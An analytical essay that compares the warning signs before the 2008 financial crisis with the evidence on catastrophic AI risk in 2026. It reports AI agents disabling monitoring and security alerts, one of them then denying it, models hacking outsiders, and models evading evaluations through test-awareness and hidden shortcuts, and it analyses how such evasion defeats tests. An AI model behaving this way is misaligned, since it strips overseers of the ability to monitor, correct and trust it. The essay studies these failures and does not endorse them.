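For pools sold in the first half of 2006, the ABX index for the lowest-rated layer covered (BBB–) stood at 73.1 on 1 June 2007. It was at 50 in July (Salmon, 2007, *New ABX Mortgage Index Still Looks Ugly*). It fell to 19.3 by the end of the year and to 5.2 by 30 June 2008, when traders expected almost everything in that layer to be lost. The June 2007 price was already alarming, some two months before the interbank market seized up. However, ABX trading only began on 19 January 2006, so regulators had no such index for the first four years of the build-up.

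The AAA index for the same pools was harder to interpret. It fell from 99.6 in June 2007 to 69.3 a year later. AAA tranches made up around 80% of the money in these pools, so the size of the total loss depended heavily on whether that price was right. Fender and Scheicher found that the top-rated indices reacted more than the lower-rated ones to investors' nervousness and to the difficulty of trading. Their explanatory variables, including housing data, together accounted for only about a fifth of the daily movement in prices.

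The BIS's *Estimating valuation losses on subprime MBS with the ABX HE index* (2008), from the international organisation that serves central banks, shows how large the error could be. At the end of May 2008, ABX prices implied losses of $250 billion on subprime securities, including $119 billion on AAA tranches. But the index covered unusually risky AAA tranches. With prices for safer ones, the estimated AAA loss was $73 billion. In *The Bear's Lair*, Stanton and Wallace (2011) concluded that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could justify AAA prices during the crisis.

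Banks still used the ABX index to help value their subprime investments. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, looked to it for guidance when it wrote down its subprime holdings by $10 billion in December 2007. If the index exaggerated the fall in prices, banks could therefore report exaggerated losses, which could lead other banks to stop lending.

### Who held the losses, and who owed whom

The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, describes the financial system as highly exposed to a fall in house prices because it had been integral to the housing boom. Regulators could infer this from public information, but they could not see how the exposure was distributed, so even a perfect estimate of the total would not have shown which banks were in danger. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), nobody in 2008 had an overview of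 the whole market for structured credit, meaning loans repackaged into tranches. Most data stayed inside individual firms, and the authorities that collected some of it shared little with one another.

Company accounts provided only part of the missing information. Investors who planned to hold their securities to maturity could account for them differently from banks that traded them, so published write-downs could fall short of the losses that market prices implied. The BIS said the size of this effect was hard to determine.

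Information about overnight funding was also incomplete. Investment banks financed much of their business with repos, in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of securities and lenders advance 98% of their value. If the lenders will advance only 90% the next morning, the bank must find $8 billion that day or start selling securities. Outsiders could see the LIBOR-OIS spread, which covers loans without collateral, but nobody published comprehensive figures on how much each firm borrowed through repos and on what terms.

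The exposures between firms caused the most confusion after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Many firms had sold credit default swaps on Lehman, contracts that would pay out if it defaulted. Press reports put the total at more than $400 billion, and people feared that the payouts would bring down more banks. In October the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, which keeps records of such trades, said it expected net payments of about $6 billion, according to Naked Capitalism's *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* (2008).

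Both figures could be correct. If one bank sells $10 billion of protection on Lehman and buys $10 billion from another bank, the two trades add $20 billion to the gross total while the first bank's net exposure is zero. Market participants had worried for weeks about the net figure, which the clearing corporation could estimate from records it already held.

A small net total is only partly reassuring, because a single firm may owe most of it. The insurer AIG had sold swaps on mortgage securities without offsetting them, and the US government had to rescue it the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

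Regulators have since closed some of these gaps. Dealers must now report many derivatives trades, and authorities have more data on repos and bond trades. Danielsson and Uthemann think this has helped somewhat, but they say the barriers between authorities remain and the volume of data makes it hard to process.

### Do financial precedents mislead?

Timothy Geithner, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the crisis and then the US Treasury, later wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". One reason to agree is that they are rare. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year in 43, according to the database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. In the databases Stulz reviews, the United States had only one financial crisis between the Second World War and 2007, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

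Researchers address this by pooling countries, which assumes that what follows a boom in Denmark helps predict what will follow one in Spain. That assumption doesn't always hold. The household red zone raised the probability of a crisis by 30 percentage points in developed countries but by only 2 in developing ones, though there were just 106 observations for the latter. Crises also cluster in time. In one database of 18 developed countries, 11 entered a crisis in 2008, so 50 crises provide fewer than 50 independent tests. Historians also disagree about what counts as a crisis. One chronology lists British crises in 1984 and 1995 that two others omit, and the overall frequency ranges from 2.6% to 4% a year depending on the chronology.

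More fundamentally, Danielsson and Uthemann object that each crisis is unique in the details that matter to regulators. After 2008 it was obvious that banks had been holding tranches whose risks they modelled very badly. They argue that finding this problem beforehand was practically impossible because it was one signal among an almost unlimited number, most of them false. They add that supervisors would have prevented any crisis they could see coming.

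The argument's last step is too quick because it assumes that supervisors always act on what they foresee. The rest is a strong case against trying to predict how a crisis will unfold, but a weaker one against general warnings. A bank with more capital can absorb losses from subprime mortgages, office blocks or foreign bonds, so a regulator who sees a dangerous credit boom can raise capital requirements without knowing where the losses will appear. But a statistical pattern may stop holding once regulators rely on it, because banks adapt to the new rules.

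Precedents misled people before 2008, but it mattered a great deal which ones they chose. US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and the models used to value subprime securities depended on assumptions about future house prices. Analysts who relied on the post-war US record had good grounds to expect modest losses, while those who looked at credit booms in other countries had good grounds to expect trouble, though not to say when it would come.

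## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk do decision-makers have now?

In December 2026, ministers have more evidence about some AI dangers than others. Victims report AI-assisted hacking, so officials can count cases. For biological misuse and loss of control, officials have to rely on tests of what AI models can do, scattered incidents and argument.

| | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
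|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of harm | Breach reports and exploited software flaws, with AI's share uncertain | No established count of attacks with AI's help | No catastrophes, only tests and smaller incidents |
| Precedents | Decades of hacking by people | A few small attacks without AI, and natural epidemics | None on a catastrophic scale |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks to months | Perhaps none before an attack | Unknown, and perhaps too slow to help |
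| Who holds the data | Victims, regulators, security firms and AI companies | AI companies and governments | Mostly AI companies, with some outside testers |

Researchers measure the general capability of AI models, which is relevant to all three dangers, much more closely than anyone measures the dangers themselves.

### Counting cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using programs that direct an AI model to search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security testers had originally designed these programs to check their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to breach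 the European Commission in October.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At the spring rate, it would have received at most about 107 reports in 16 days, so the excess is more than 700. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a similar way, by subtracting the number expected in a normal year from the number recorded. This method is good at showing that something has changed but can't identify the cause. Many of the Japanese breaches probably involved AI, but a single break-in at a firm that stores data for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports.

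Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, are harder to interpret. By mid-November, more than 100,000 were on record for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But defenders also use AI to find flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC notes that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. More searching finds more flaws, just as more COVID testing found more cases in March 2020. When a software maker finds a flaw before attackers do and fixes it, the danger falls, provided users install the fix.

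Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before. Even at that share, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, more than twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total.

Official statements also changed late. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC said attacks had been rising since September. Both statements can be true, since attacks can rise markedly without keeping pace with the discovery of flaws. Still, someone relying on public statements would have learned of the rise about two to three months after it began. British ministers in March 2020 got better hospital data sooner than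 that, but nobody has evidence nearly as prompt for the other AI dangers.

### Whether AI caused a given attack

Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI-driven attack by its speed, its exhaustive searching or the traces of a known program. According to the NCSC, current tools are easy to detect, but future ones may be stealthier. If attackers switch to them, the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rises. Similarly, the British COVID count became harder to interpret when community testing ended.

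Even if investigators find traces of Artex on a server, they learn only that the attacker used AI, not whether the attack would have happened without it. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in these incidents were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A human hacker could have found the same forgotten password. AI mainly speeds up the search, so that a mistake which might have gone unnoticed for years is found in minutes. Investigators can't prove that AI made the difference in one particular attack, but if many similar attacks happened soon after attackers began using AI, there would be little doubt that it had contributed.

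Tests give some warning of what attackers may be able to do later. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test system for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A week earlier, the NCSC had said that the tools used in the autumn's attacks offered typical attackers nothing new. Those attackers often relied on cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, so the test is probably a better guide to next year's attacks than to this autumn's.

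Even the best of these counts mostly cover ordinary crime. A catastrophic attack, such as one that disabled electricity and hospitals across a country for weeks, would be a different kind of event. The base rate for influenza pandemics has the same weakness, since only one of those pandemics killed tens of millions of people.

### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological weapons consists mainly of the information models can provide and the risks companies have been unable to rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

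When a company can't rule out that its model would help a novice build a weapon, it has good reason to take precautions, but this is fairly weak evidence of danger. The model may really provide that help, or the company's tests may be too crude to tell. Building a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back.

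Biological attacks before AI were few and small. In 2001, for example, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Such attacks show that someone with the means may be willing to try, but estimating AI's effect would require comparing how many people try and succeed with its help and without it. Public health agencies would eventually detect an outbreak through the same hospitals and laboratories that detected COVID-19, but only after the attack, and investigators might never learn whether a model had helped.

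### Loss of control

No AI system has escaped human control on a catastrophic scale. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to do so, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Decision-makers also have evidence from laboratory tests, theoretical arguments and smaller incidents. In the summer of 2026, for instance, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

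If the AI systems of 2025 could not have caused a catastrophe, the years without one are not evidence that more capable systems would be safe. The safety record would become informative once systems had the relevant capabilities, but by then a bad result could do great harm.

The judgement that current systems were too weak may be out of date, because much has changed since Bengio and colleagues published it in February 2026. They drew on evidence from before December 2025 and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour.

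### How researchers measure capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most of them uses the average time of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task, checks whether the model passed by cheating, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

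probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a two-hour horizon and *b* is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

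In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds for a year, horizons grow

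2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10-fold.

A scientific assessment based on year-old evidence may therefore describe models with a tenth of the time horizon of current ones. SAGE's modellers made the same kind of error in March 2020 because their data was late, though their error was proportionally smaller.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. COVID case counts were also a better guide to growth than to size, as long as officials detected a constant share of infections. METR's data may have a comparable problem if METR used more skilled people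 for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

Long time horizons are hard to measure. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

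### Forecasters had the trend and still expected too little

Since the trend was public, forecasters could have extrapolated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most groups had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

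| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
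| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above average but still missed by a wide margin. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often picking a number halfway between two trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier rate. The second was expecting test scores to rise linearly. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%, so people who expect it to rise from 10% to only 12% in that time will guess too low.

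The first mistake was fairly reasonable at the time. The second resembles one people made in March 2020, when they missed fast growth because the counts were still small.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and that most of the others were fairly close. The clear exception was a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. A forecast that looks wrong early may still prove close. In January 2026, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too conservative. METR's figure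 in November was 27 hours, although it was measured on the new tasks.

So there was clear evidence that AI was becoming more capable, and many informed people still gave it too little weight. They made this mistake under unusually good conditions, with numerical scores and published results every few months. That is a reason to doubt forecasts about dangers that nobody can measure. But it doesn't show that people underestimate those dangers, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still overestimate the harm that will result.

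### Why capability is not a measure of danger

A model's time horizon doesn't measure the other factors that affect whether its capabilities lead to harm. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief break in or help the bank fix the flaw. Which happens more often depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly banks install updates. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

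Test scores can also exaggerate what models do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually mark them, while real work tends to depend on colleagues, context and judgement. In its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgement and asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

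Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to reading the METR trend as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but a weaker one to the claim that progress is fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far below METR's level, but double the 23% estimated for March, seven months earlier.

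Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not be enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Greenwood and colleagues could estimate the probability of a financial crisis from fast growth in debt and house prices because they had 50 past crises to count. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe from a time horizon of 27 hours, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

Low capability is good evidence that a model is safe, because a model that can't carry out a long and complicated plan probably can't seize control of anything important. High capability doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it means decision-makers need some other reason to think the model is safe, such as evidence about its behaviour or the safeguards around it.

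### Who holds the evidence

AI companies hold much of that other evidence. They have the models before anyone else and can see how employees and customers use them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, since publishing it could help competitors.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This reason may well be sincere, and it is partly a safety argument if faster competition is dangerous. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say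 where they depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning that connects the evidence to those conclusions.

Those conclusions still changed some forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a group of forecasters responded by making their predictions much earlier. They now all expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before the assessment, the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it an even chance before 2029.

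METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Publishing it would be valuable because more people could debate what it means, but the evidence would remain ambiguous.

For some misuse, nobody has the evidence. A company can search its own service's records for signs of an attack, but it has no records to search when someone downloads an open model and runs it privately. The NCSC named cheap open models among the causes of the autumn's rise in attacks, so records are missing even for the kind of misuse that is counted best.

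### The evidence dilemma, and two missing instruments

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI capabilities change faster than people can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Acting early is risky too, because a government may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm.

For cyberattacks, the dilemma is fairly mild. Installing updates and removing forgotten passwords is worthwhile whether AI was behind 20% or 80% of this autumn's breaches. The dilemma is much more severe for loss of control, because the strongest measures, such as a pause in development, are expensive and the evidence for them may not become conclusive in time.

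Public health surveillance eases a similar dilemma during an epidemic. Sick people go to hospital for treatment, and doctors in many countries must by law report certain diseases, so the evidence reaches officials even when it embarrasses someone. Breach reports work in roughly the same way, which is why Japan has a count. Reporting on the behaviour of AI models depends more on the companies' cooperation. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as voluntary, but say a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law. Better reporting rules would help with incidents, but they could not provide anything like a daily count of hospital patients for a catastrophe that has not begun.

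Decision-makers also have no market price that measures catastrophic AI risk. In June 2007 a regulator could see from the prices of the riskiest subprime mortgages that traders expected heavy losses. The price of a share in an AI company such as Anthropic reflects the profits that investors expect, and those profits may rise with the same capabilities that worry safety researchers. A trader who thought AI would kill everyone would have little reason to bet on it, because nobody would be left to pay out. The share price could therefore keep rising whether or not the danger was real.

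## Why does the evidence not settle how dangerous AI is?

Publishing everything the AI companies know would not end the argument about how dangerous AI is, because even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what much of the confidential evidence meant. Cotra (2026) thinks "nascent" is a generous word for the science of loss-of-control risk (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

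### One behaviour, two explanations

On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's link to a monitoring system to make the program match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

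OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means continuing a task when the agent should have stopped. It also said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

An agent that pursues its task too persistently will remove a monitor that gets in the way, and so will an agent that tends to avoid oversight. The incidents OpenAI saw are about as likely under either explanation, so they do little to show which is right, however alarming they look. The false denial is some evidence that the agent was avoiding oversight, but AI agents also misreport their work for more ordinary reasons, such as losing track of what they have done.

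More incidents of the same kind would not help much without a comparison to how often agents drop other components. Over-persistence would be the better explanation if agents that copy a reference version drop monitors about as often as they drop any other component the reference lacks, but not if they drop monitors five times as often.

The security team missed its alerts under either explanation, so even the benign one is only partly reassuring. Which explanation is correct matters more for later models. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct an agent that misreads its permissions, but an agent that avoids oversight may get better at it as it becomes more capable.

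Companies also have an interest in which explanation people accept. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that incidents in which its Claude models had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back, according to a list of complaints by its critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two explanations could both be true, because a misconfiguration can explain how a model was able to reach someone else's computer but not why it broke in.

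### Tests that a dangerous model could pass

Tests before release may fail to separate a harmless quirk from a dangerous tendency. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models, lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more widespread than the company believes.

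A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether models can recognise a test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, that safe models always pass the test, and that the test catches 90 of the dangerous ones. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%. Now suppose that half of the 90 recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Then 955 models pass and 55 of them are dangerous, or nearly 6%. If every dangerous model recognises the test, all 1,000 pass and 10% of them are dangerous, the same share as before the test. A tester who sees a model pass doesn't know which of these situations applies.

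If a model misbehaves in a scenario it recognises as artificial, sceptics can reasonably say that it may have done so because nothing real was at stake. Awareness of testing therefore weakens evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety, though probably not equally, since a model that misbehaves has at least shown that it can do the harmful thing.

Training can also change how much a model reveals about its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen only the fall and concluded that it had become much more honest in its work. Google cites the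 episode as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But training adapts a model to whatever its trainers reward, and Cotra says it is hard to tell whether it has simply taught the models to game the tests. A model that does so resembles a bank that rearranges its business to satisfy a new rule. British case counts, which became misleading when community testing ended in March 2020, are a weaker parallel because the virus had not adapted to the test kits.

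### From weaker systems to stronger ones

The models that worry people most don't exist yet, so researchers have to infer their behaviour from weaker ones. Anthropic, for example, bases part of its case that its current models are safe on experience with earlier ones. It says this experience makes it unlikely that the current models have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what their developers intend. The company also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

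Inferring a new model's behaviour from an earlier one's is sensible when the two are similar in capability. Successive models from one company have a lot in common, and a doctor would likewise expect a drug that is safe at 10 milligrams to be safe at 11. The inference is much weaker when the new model is far more capable. A model too weak to seize control of anything important won't do so, whether or not it would if it were stronger. Its good behaviour is therefore almost no evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

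In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low for the models it had in July. But they based this best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

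The review was fairly light, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

If the models are safe because they are weak, that reassurance becomes less relevant with each more capable model. And if the company's methods can't reliably detect a higher risk, they may not show when the models are no longer safe.

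METR had taken a similar position earlier in the year on a different danger, AI that automates research and development and so speeds up its own improvement. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found that the evidence was not enough to show it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

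Later evidence persuaded METR. It included METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This lack of reports is more informative than most, because many people were using the model by then and some would probably have noticed such automation.

By the autumn METR was less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction. Models scored so high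 on Anthropic's best tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. The commentary also describes an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

### Four years without a catastrophe

An insurer who can't learn much from inspecting a building can still look up how often similar buildings burn down. The corresponding record for AI is short and contains no catastrophes. General-purpose AI has been in wide use for four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

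Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives

probability of the event in the next trial = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no catastrophes in four years, this is 1/6, or about 17% a year. Another standard approach is to ask how high the annual probability *p* could be before four quiet years became too surprising. With the usual 5% cutoff,

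(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

Four years without an AI catastrophe are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any annual risk up to about 53%. Even if the risk were 50% each year, four years in a row would pass without a catastrophe about 6% of the time.

The figure of 1/6 is a poor estimate of the danger. Before any data arrive, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is absurdly high for a catastrophe, and four years are too few to correct it. A sceptic might instead start with a risk of 1 in 1,000, as if they had already seen 998 quiet years. Four more quiet years would reduce that only to 1 in 1,004, so in both cases the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

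The record also does little to settle disagreements. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 10% a year and another thinks it is 1%. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is about 66% on the first view and 96% on the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is only about 1.5. The space shuttle's nine successful launches were stronger evidence than those four years would be. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound down to 1% a year.

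Starting the record in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, would make it longer but not more informative, because the programs of the 1960s could not have caused a catastrophe. Seventy years without one give an annual risk estimate of 1 in 72 and an upper bound of about 4%, but including the early years makes these figures falsely reassuring. The years since 2022 have a milder form of the same problem. The calculation treats each year as another trial of the same thing, but AI has been changing so fast that the systems of 2023 are a poor stand-in for those of 2027.

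The risk of extinction is also harder to judge from the past, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this selection effect, but the effect doesn't make four quiet years more reassuring.

### What eight weeks of argument achieved

People who lack a base rate tend to use one from something else, and they choose different ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran in April and May 2023 to test whether such people could reach agreement by debating.

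The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks they all read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

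| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

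(All figures are medians.)

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to an outside development, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

Both groups expected very powerful AI this century and gave similar estimates of severe harm over a thousand years, but they disagreed about how quickly such AI would change the world. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Each is a kind of base rate, and no observation from 2023 could show which one applies to AI. The concerned participants were also more willing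 to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute asked participants to find "cruxes", which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100. The best one they shared was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

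The reason such a good question achieves so little is partly mathematical. Someone who reasons consistently can't expect to change their mind in a known direction, since they would already have done so. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming discovery. The discovery would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%:

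0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

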